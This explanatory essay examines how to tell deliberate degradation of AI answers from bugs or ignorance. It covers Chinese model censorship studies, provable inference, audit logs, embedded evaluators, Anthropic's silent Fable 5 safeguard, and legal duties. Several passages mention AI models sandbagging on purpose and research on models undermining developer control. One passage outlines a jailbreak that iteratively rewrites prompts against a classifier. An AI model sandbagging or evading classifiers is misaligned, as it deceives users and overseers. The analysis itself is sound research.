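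BaiChuan refused 60.23% of the questions asked in Chinese, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. The Chinese models' answers were also shorter on average, even after Pan and Xu excluded refusals. Completely inaccurate answers made up 8.32% to about 22% of the Chinese models' responses, compared with 6% to 10% for the American ones. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

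These differences could come from rules that require companies to restrict political content. They could also come from sparse training data, because decades of censorship have removed much of this content from the Chinese internet. Pan and Xu tried several ways to tell these explanations apart.

The researchers asked every model except Ernie Bot the questions in both English and Chinese. If gaps in Chinese text were the whole explanation, a model should do much better in English. All the models refused more often in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. This is good evidence that the language of the training data isn't the only cause. It isn't conclusive, because a Chinese company may also have used less English text about Chinese dissidents, or filtered it out.

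Pan and Xu also looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, where the gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller. This is evidence against explaining the larger gap on other questions by a general lack of skill or a general habit of refusing. It is weaker evidence against a shortage of Chinese training data, because Pan and Xu chose the less sensitive topics partly by checking that Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine, had information about them. Chinese training data on those topics was therefore probably more plentiful too.

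A third comparison was between Chinese models released before and after the country's rules on generative AI took effect on August 15, 2023. The study's version of ChatGLM came out before that date and refused far less often than the later Chinese models. But it is a single model, and Pan and Xu point out that its academic origins could also explain the difference. They caution that their study doesn't establish that regulation caused the censorship.

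These measures don't fully separate withholding from ignorance. Pan and Xu counted short answers as refusals if they contained certain phrases, including the Chinese for "I don't know", which could be a true answer from a model that lacked the information. They also acknowledge that an inaccurate answer can come from a filter or from a model inventing facts it never learned. An indirect question could help separate these causes. If a model that called Liu a Japanese scientist correctly named the winner of the 2010 Nobel Peace Prize, ignorance would be a poor explanation for its first answer.

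Official documents provide evidence that the models' answers can't. China's 2023 rules ban several kinds of political content and require security assessments before many services launch. Pan and Xu quote a government report that companies had improved their software for blocking politically sensitive material. They also found that some prompts made Ernie Bot end the conversation and erase it from the user's history. Missing training data can't explain the erasure, because deleting a user's history takes software outside the model. The published rules also raise the prior odds of deliberate restriction, so the overall case for it is strong, though it's hard to say how much of any one model's inaccuracy comes from policy.

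A government can also affect models without their developers intending it. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* found evidence of censorship bias in every model it tested. Fortune (2026) reported on research suggesting that China's control of information also affects American models through their training data, but noted that the research didn't show Beijing had deliberately manipulated them. In that case, officials meant to control the Chinese media, and the gap in an American model's answer is an unplanned, indirect effect.

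### Records that could settle the matter

A provider could use its records to answer many of the questions that behaviour leaves open. A log of classifier triggers would list, for each request, the time, the classifier's score, the threshold and what the service did next. If a customer complained about an answer, the provider could check whether a classifier had triggered on that request. The log wouldn't need to include the customer's text, so the provider could keep it after deleting the conversation.

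A configuration history would show what changed and when, who approved it, and what reason they gave. If quality fell an hour after an engineer switched on a rule for the affected topic, a separate bug would be an unlikely explanation. Test results from before the change would help show whether the harm was intended, merely foreseen, or unforeseen. In the Volkswagen case, prosecutors relied on this kind of evidence to show who had approved the cheating.

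With a notice on each response, customers could learn without an investigation which model answered, how much reasoning effort the service allowed, and whether a safeguard had intervened. Forethought proposes that companies pledge not to use undisclosed interventions that apply only under certain conditions, and that they publish "system specs" describing how the whole service should behave, not just the model. Employees who found a violation would then have a clear standard to cite when reporting it.

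All these records come from the party under suspicion. A provider could make them harder to rewrite undetected by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of its configuration every day, since altered files would no longer match it. But a matching fingerprint wouldn't show that the records were complete or true when the provider made them.

### Proving which model answered

Cryptography can remove some of the need for trust. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that lets a provider prove that a particular model produced a particular reply. It works as follows:

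1. The provider publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fits only one exact set of weights. The weights stay secret.
2. A customer sends a prompt, and the provider returns a reply.
3. The provider's software processes the prompt and reply again and produces a proof that the committed model generated those tokens.
4. The customer's computer checks the proof against the commitment. If the provider used other weights, it should be unable to produce a proof that passes.

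Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports that the commitment takes about 39 minutes to make and covers around 16 million requests. In tests on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters, a proof was 18.78 MB and took an ordinary processor about 17 seconds to check. The system is limited to requests of 1,024 tokens, far too short for most coding sessions.

Proving a reply also took about 72 times as much GPU time as producing it, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Proving every reply would therefore be impractical, but proving one in a thousand would add only about 7% to the GPU time. Since the proof comes after the reply, customers could choose which replies to challenge once the provider had answered. This is hypothetical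 for now, because neither Anthropic nor any other lab plans to deploy the system, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту*.

Anthropic's mathematical proofs cover a formal version of the protocol, and Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the formal version and the working code all match. Kind separates the integrity of the model from that of the input, the settings and the output. A proof about the model should expose a cheaper substitute, a steering vector or a low-rank add-on, because each changes the calculation. Even a perfect proof would not expose an instruction that the provider had secretly added to the prompt, unless the customer could check all the text the model received. It also would not expose a weakness that was already in the committed weights, such as trained sandbagging.

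A failed proof wouldn't show intent either. A server that loaded the wrong weights by accident would fail the same way as one that swapped the model to save money.

Cheaper methods give statistical evidence instead of proof. In Token-DiFR, which Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, developed, the provider and the tester agree on the model, its settings and a random seed, the number that determines the server's random draws. For each possible token i, the server adds a random number gᵢ to the model's raw score ℓᵢ and picks the token with the highest total:

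zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

where T is the temperature. A tester with the same weights and seed can recalculate every total and see which token should have won. If the provider's token differs, the tester records how far its total falls short. For example, if the tester gets 5.5 for one word and 5.2 for the word the provider returned, the gap is 0.3. Matching tokens score zero.

Honest servers match the tester on more than 98% of tokens, and their gaps are usually small. The tester averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold set from honest servers. Karvonen and colleagues detected 4-bit quantization almost perfectly within 300 tokens, while smaller changes typically took 1,000 to 5,000. When they allowed for several kinds of hardware, the test was poor at detecting a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 on one of the three models. The method adds almost nothing to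 the provider's costs, but the tester needs the weights, so only an auditor with special access could use it on a closed model.

Secure hardware could cover more of the service. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes servers that must be verified as trustworthy before they can read encrypted data. In such systems, a chip typically takes a fingerprint of the server's software and signs it with a key built in by the manufacturer. Anthropic aims to protect its weights and its users' data. But if the fingerprint also covered the classifiers, system prompts and routing rules, an auditor could review that software once and customers could check that it was still running. Customers would have to trust the auditor and the chipmaker, and the signature would not show why anyone had written a rule.

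### Evaluators inside the companies

People with access to a company's staff and systems can investigate the reasons for a measured difference. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team's six members have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

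This is a large change from METR's earlier arrangement. Under the old terms, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report to write *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on October 20. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions.

The redactions were much heavier in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. METR was allowed to disclose this and to describe which conclusions depended on the missing material, so readers know how much they are taking on trust but can't check the reasoning. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The assessment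 covered the pace of research rather than degraded answers, but an investigation of intent could easily run into the same difficulty.

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation has a narrower task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their developers' control and whether their reasoning would reveal it. That work could produce evidence about models' own strategies, including sandbagging.

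Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the limits of its six-week project. Transluce staff will see the raw reasoning of a handful of models and some of OpenAI's internal tests, but Transluce says this is "not comparable" to employee-level access. Transluce can request more access and will publish which requests OpenAI refuses. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI can also request redactions of non-public information, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report.

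*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators employee-level access. It quotes a restriction on Apollo that matters particularly for questions of intent. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a manager had ordered a hidden rule, and no document recorded the order, OpenAI could keep that statement out of the public report by declining to confirm it. Apollo could then disclose only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions.

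OpenAI's first assessments also focus on models during training and internal use. Evaluators investigating a complaint about the public service would need its routing and classifier logs for the dates in question.

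## What unresolved attribution does to trust and accountability

Few customers will have an evaluator inside the company investigate their complaint. Most have only an answer that seems worse than it should be, and they still have to decide whether to trust it, redo the work or change providers.

### Visible and silent mistakes

The day after Fable 5's release, a writer at Understanding AI asked it "What is protein?" and the service switched the conversation to an older model. The switch was plainly a mistake, but a notice identified its cause. The writer could reword the question, complain or ask another company's model. A day later, the same question got a normal answer.

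A user has none of these options when the service silently weakens their answer by mistake. mkotlikov's *Fable 5 Considered Harmful* calls a mistaken refusal recoverable and a mistaken silent degradation undetectable. The user will probably reword the prompt first, since a vague prompt is a common reason for a vague answer. If that fails, they may check their data, then their code, and eventually abandon the idea they were working on. None of these steps can uncover the real cause. The user also pays full price for every attempt. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

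Even a user the safeguard never affected can be left wondering whether it did. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 Silent Sabotage Mode*, Dutton says he tried the model on a machine learning project on release day and found it no better than Opus 4.8. He planned to try again the next day in case he was using it wrongly. Then he read about the safeguard and wrote that he would never know whether it had affected him. Anthropic's estimate that the safeguard would affect 0.03% of traffic makes this unlikely for an ordinary project, but Dutton couldn't check. He decided to cancel his subscription, and worried that OpenAI might add a similar safeguard.

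The 0.03% figure is also less reassuring than it looks because, as mkotlikov points out, it measures how often the safeguard acts, not how often it is wrong. If 100 of the 300 affected requests per million came from people building frontier models, the other 200 would be mistakes. An ordinary user would face only a 0.02% risk on each request, but two thirds of the interventions would affect the wrong people. Nobody outside Anthropic could find out the actual proportion of mistakes.

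### What a failed experiment is worth

Suppose a researcher thinks that a new training method makes small models more accurate, and asks an AI model to write the code for a test. She starts out thinking the method has a 50% chance of working. With competent code, a method that works will show an improvement 80% of the time, and one that doesn't will appear to show one 5% of the time. The test shows no improvement, so the probability that the method works falls to

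0.5 × 0.20 / (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.17

and she reasonably drops it.

Now suppose a hidden safeguard weakened the code, so that a working method would show an improvement only 30% of the time. The correct probability after the same result is

0.5 × 0.70 / (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.42

Because she doesn't know about the weakening, she still believes it is 17% and abandons an idea that is almost as likely to work as not. If she publishes the negative result, others may abandon it too.

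Repeating an experiment may not reveal a weakness in its code. Researchers often compare a new method with an established one whose code is already public. If an AI model writes only the new method's code, a hidden weakness will make the new method look worse in every run, so ten runs will give similar results.

Experiments also become less informative for researchers whose code is fine, because a safeguard might have weakened it. If a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that a safeguard interfered, a failed test lowers her estimate that the idea works to 24% rather than 17%. To learn as much as she would without that doubt, she would have to check the code line by line or repeat the work with another model.

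Some researchers responded to this uncertainty by avoiding the model. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes conversations with many friends in AI safety research during the first 24 hours. Almost none could tell whether their work would trigger the safeguard, and they were extremely hesitant to use Fable. The sample is only one person's friends on one day, but Anthropic had reason to encourage their work.

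The same post argues that silence removes the pressure to fix mistakes. Users who see a wrongful block can report it, and the provider can use the reports to make its classifier more accurate. If the safeguard is silent, users can't report its mistakes because they don't know it acted. The provider could also gradually widen the safeguard's scope, and outsiders would notice only that the model seemed somewhat worse.

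### Reactions to the Fable 5 safeguard

Critics objected to the safeguard for different reasons. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, objected mainly to its secrecy. Writing in Interconnects, he accepted that Anthropic had the right to restrict its model, and called the visible filters for biology and cybersecurity frustrating but consistent. But he could not trust a model that became less capable without notice, and he asked why Anthropic had not used a visible downgrade for AI research as well. When Anthropic did so, he credited it for acting quickly but said the change did not fully repair the broken trust.

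Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, was more concerned about the reputation of AI safety. In a post quoted by Goldman, he wrote that the policy greatly strengthened the argument that safety "has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Anthropic had given a safety reason for a restriction that also held back its competitors. Outsiders could not tell how much each motive had mattered, which gave people who already doubted the company's safety claims a new reason to doubt them.

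Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected to the imbalance of power. Willison reproduced his argument that a company worried about AI accelerating its own development should stop using its best model for frontier research and let everyone else have it. Anthropic had done the reverse, so Howard thought the policy didn't match its stated purpose, though he didn't want development to slow down. Making the safeguard visible doesn't answer his objection, because Anthropic can still use the full model for work that it restricts for others.

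These reactions show that the policy reduced trust in Anthropic among well-known researchers, including some who usually side with the company on safety. They don't show how many customers left or how long the distrust lasted. Several of the critics build or promote open models, which compete with Anthropic's. Other prominent users praised the release, including Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who found that Fable 5 outperformed almost every other public model he had used.

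### The case for secrecy

Anthropic defended secrecy by arguing that violators can use notices to find a way past a filter. The UK AI Security Institute has published an attack called boundary-point jailbreaking, which repeatedly rewrites a prompt based on whether a classifier flagged the last version. According to the LessWrong post, this attack found prompts that worked generally against Anthropic's classifiers.

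A simple example shows roughly how much a notice helps an attacker who has 1,000 versions of a request, ordered from harmless to clearly forbidden. With a notice, the attacker needs about ten tries to find where the filter starts to trigger, because each test of the middle version rules out half of the remaining range. If there is no notice and the filter lowers the success rate from 80% to 70%, the attacker needs about 290 graded answers to judge each version reliably, and roughly 3,000 for the whole search.

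One commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* expected Chinese developers to learn to recognise weakened answers within hours. Another replied that this would be hard for anyone who had never seen the model's full ability in the field. The second commenter has a point, because the public never had an unrestricted version for comparison. Still, a well-funded laboratory could overcome this obstacle much more easily than a student wondering about a bad answer.

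A third commenter's experience supports both sides. Fable 5's cybersecurity filter interrupted an ordinary debugging question, so the commenter opened a new chat, explained what had happened, and got help. The commenter recovered in a few minutes because the block was visible, but a dishonest user could have told the same story. A provider that expects this kind of probing has to broaden its visible filter, which blocks more harmless requests.

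Anthropic accepted that drawback when it made the safeguard visible. Its spokesperson warned Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers. Its biology filter gives some idea of how serious the drawback can be. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic chose to launch the model with almost all biology questions blocked rather than delay its release by weeks or months. On August 7, about two months after launch, it introduced a new classifier that reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research.

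For legitimate users, a visible filter that makes ten times as many mistakes as a silent one is still better if each silent mistake does more than ten times as much harm. Rewording a blocked question usually takes minutes, while wrongly abandoning a research project can waste months. This comparison leaves out the security benefit of silence, which could outweigh everything else if the forbidden knowledge were dangerous enough. But Anthropic used visible filters for biological weapons, where the danger is easiest to see, and kept the silent one for AI development. The LessWrong post describes this as puzzling, since a security argument for silence should apply at least as strongly to biology and hacking.

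Providers can also check who is asking. Anthropic, for example, gives verified life science professionals access to models with less restrictive biology safeguards. Verification takes effort and excludes people without the right credentials, but it lets a provider reduce mistakes without hiding anything from the people it approves.

### Why a truthful denial is hard to believe

While fixing the server bugs of August 2025, Anthropic responded to the suspicion that it was saving money on computing by saying it never intentionally lowered quality "as a result of demand or other factors" (quoted in Willison, 2025). In April 2026, Anthropic wrote in its explanation of the faults in Claude Code, "We never intentionally degrade our models." Less than seven weeks later, it released Fable 5 with a safeguard intended to make some answers worse.

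There is no evidence that the April statement was false when Anthropic made it. The company was replying to complaints about a coding tool, and it backed up the statement with specific causes and dates. But a customer who took "never" as a promise about the future was wrong by June, and would not have known this if Anthropic hadn't published the policy.

A denial is weak evidence when an honest company and a dishonest one would both issue it. Suppose a customer thinks there is a 10% chance that a provider is secretly weakening answers. An honest provider will always deny it, and a dishonest one will deny it 90% of the time. After the denial, the probability is

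0.10 × 0.90 / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 0.09

so the customer has learned almost nothing. If the provider instead lets an independent auditor examine its records, and a dishonest provider would pass such an audit only 5% of the time, a pass lowers the probability to about 0.6%. An honest provider therefore has a strong reason to want its service audited, because otherwise it can't distinguish itself from a dishonest one.

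The outcry may have taught other providers that it is safer to say nothing about such policies. Anthropic drew criticism because it disclosed its policy, and a company that had hidden everything would probably have avoided that criticism, at least until someone leaked it. One commenter on the LessWrong post disagreed, arguing that full secrecy would have alienated some of Anthropic's own researchers and that a later leak would have done far more damage. That prospect deters only a company that thinks a leak is likely.

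Social media companies have had the same problem with shadow banning for years. The Conversation's *What is shadowbanning?* reports that platforms have explained suspected cases as technical glitches, unengaging posts or chance. These closely match the innocent explanations for a bad AI answer: a server bug, a poor prompt and random sampling. Platforms also tend to deny shadow banning only in its original, narrow sense, as Twitter did in 2018. Nicholas (2022), in *Shadowbanning*, describes a cycle in which users accuse a platform, it issues a carefully vague denial, and the users accuse it of gaslighting them.

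*Shadowbanning is not a thing* (Cotter, 2023) draws on interviews with 17 Instagram influencers and a collection of online posts and videos. Because people assume that a platform understands its own algorithms best, it can make users doubt what they know and discredit its critics, which Cotter calls "black box gaslighting". She adds that a platform's own account is only partial and that users' understanding also has value.

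An AI provider has at least as much authority over its users. If it tells them to write better prompts, few can prove that their prompts were good enough. But the innocent explanation is often correct, as it was for the August 2025 bugs, and Cotter's interviews can't establish how often a platform's denial is false. Suspicion does harm even when it is wrong. The University of Michigan's *Shadowbanning* (2024) describes research in which many users who believed that a platform had shadow banned them felt frustrated and thought badly of the platform.

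### Whom people blame

Uncertainty about the cause can also lead people to blame the wrong party. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites an experiment based on publicised AI failures. When a failure involved a moral violation, participants thought the AI had acted more wrongly, but they did not extend this judgment to the organisation, programmers or users behind it. If people react the same way to a weakened answer, they may complain about a stupid or dishonest model and never ask what the company did. In another study cited there, people expected developers to pay more than users for harm caused by machines, so they may want a company to pay even when they morally blame its product.

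People seem to rely heavily on what they think someone intended or could foresee. In the first experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a user gave an AI system a harmless goal, and the system chose a harmful method that lost money. Participants judged the system more severely than the user for causing the loss and considered it more blameworthy. Intent or foreseeability came up in 26% of their explanations, more often than any other factor. The participants had read a description of what happened, which the user of a silently weakened service doesn't have.

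Whether people suspect misconduct may depend on whether they have been prompted to consider it. Banks (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, interviewed 28 non-experts about language models. Only about a third mentioned bad behaviour when the questions were general, but it came up more as the questions became more specific. Similarly, Dutton first wondered whether he was using Fable 5 wrongly and suspected sabotage only after reading about the policy.

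None of these studies tested how people respond when a failure has no clear cause and the provider denies responsibility. An experiment could show all participants the same flawed answers and tell half the participants that the provider sometimes secretly weakens answers. Some participants would then read only the provider's denial, while others would read the denial with an auditor's report. The results would show how much disclosing this policy increases suspicion of ordinary errors, and how much of that suspicion an audit removes.

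### Promises and legal duties

According to a passage of Claude's constitution quoted by Forethought, Claude should help to the best of its ability or make clear where it is failing to, "rather than deceptively sandbagging its response". This promise covers how Anthropic trains the model, but not anything else the service does to its answers.

Forethought's proposed "system specs" would close this gap by holding the whole service to the standard that now covers only the model. Companies would also have to disclose any conditional intervention prominently, not in an unfamiliar section of a long technical document. Beyond competition between AI companies, Forethought worries that a provider could use the same methods to make answers less honest on a sensitive subject, or to treat one political group or one person differently, and that governments could press it to do so. Forethought admits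 that a voluntary pledge offers fairly weak protection and wants outside verification to follow.

In the United States, the most relevant existing law is the ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. It covers AI services like most other businesses. A statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices, and the FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended this. In 2014, for example, the FTC sued AT&T for slowing the connections of phone customers who had paid for "unlimited" data, arguing that the company had not adequately disclosed the practice. AT&T settled for $60 million in 2019.

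Anthropic disclosed the Fable 5 safeguard in the system card but not in its launch post, where it promised that users would know when a fallback happened. The FTC could argue that a reasonable customer would read only the post. Anthropic could reply that it published the policy on release day and that the policy would affect very few customers. A practice can also be unfair if it causes substantial harm that customers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by its benefits. Not telling customers makes harm harder for them to avoid, but any security benefit would count in Anthropic's favour.

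The FTC is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI but has not announced any finding about hidden degradation. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reports that the agency sent each company about 50 pages of demands for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On October 26 it also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and people at other AI companies have received similar demands. Curi doesn't mention hidden degradation, though documents about safeguards and marketing could well cover it.

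European Union law imposes a more specific duty to explain hidden restrictions, but it was written for platforms that host users' content. Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, a hosting company that removes a user's post or makes it less visible because the post is illegal or breaks the company's rules must generally give the user a clear and specific reason. The company must also disclose any use of automation in the decision and explain how the user can challenge the decision.

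Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal researcher, used the Digital Services Act against X, formerly Twitter. In October 2023, X made his account harder to find after he posted criticism of the European Commission's campaign for a law on detecting child abuse images. He sued, and in July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that X had broken its contract with him as a paying customer and had failed to give the explanation the act requires. Once Mekić had established that X had restricted his account, X's failure to explain was itself a violation, so he didn't have to reverse-engineer X's software or prove that anyone had targeted him.

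That is an attractive model for AI services, but probably only an analogy. Article 17 protects information that users supply, whereas a weakened answer comes from the provider's own system. Article 17 might apply if an AI company hid a chatbot or document that a customer had published on its platform, but applying it to a private answer about chip design would be a stretch.

The EU's 2019 Digital Content Directive applies more directly to AI subscriptions, because it covers digital services that businesses sell to consumers. A service must have the quality that consumers can reasonably expect, given the company's public statements. If a fault appears during a subscription, the company generally has to prove that the service met this standard. But a consumer can't treat one bad answer as a fault, because an honest model also gives some bad answers. The directive also doesn't protect the companies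 and laboratories that do most frontier AI work.

### Who should have to prove what

Normally, whoever makes an accusation has to prove it, which is hard for a customer when the provider holds all the records. In an American civil case, a court can order the provider to hand over its logs, but the customer must first state enough facts to make the claim plausible. If a safeguard is well hidden, the customer won't have those facts.

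Making the provider disprove every accusation would be unfair to the provider. Some customers who test an unchanged service will find an apparent decline by chance, and the provider would have to investigate each of their complaints. Giving each complainant the classifier's scores would also help violators learn to evade it.

A reasonable compromise is to divide the burden into two steps, as American courts do in many discrimination cases. An employee first presents evidence that suggests discrimination, and the employer must then give a legitimate reason for its decision. A customer of an AI service could first present a controlled difference, such as a drop in performance on paired prompts, that would arise by chance only once in 1,000 tests. A second, independent test would have to find the same difference. If 10,000 customers tested an honest, unchanged service, about ten would pass the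 first test by luck, and almost certainly none would pass both. If both tests found the difference, the provider would have to explain it from its records, which an independent examiner could read without revealing the filter's settings to the customer.

This procedure would work for a company or a group of users who can run thousands of prompts. It would not help much if someone got one weak answer on a rare subject, because no test can establish much from a single case. That person needs to be notified when a safeguard has changed an answer, or to have a right to ask afterwards whether one did. The procedure also depends on the provider's records showing the cause of the weak answers, which they might not if the model had learned to sandbag by itself.

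Keeping records also has drawbacks. Anthropic required Fable 5 users to let it store their prompts and answers for 30 days. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known set of reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluations under those terms because it didn't want to expose its private questions. A log that records only the safeguard's decisions, without the text, would avoid most of this problem.

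If a provider has no such log, a court could assume that the missing records would have supported the customer, as courts sometimes do when a company destroys evidence it had a duty to keep. This would be fair only if the provider had a duty to keep the logs before it deleted them. Otherwise, a provider that had deleted its logs under an ordinary privacy policy could lose a case over a server bug.
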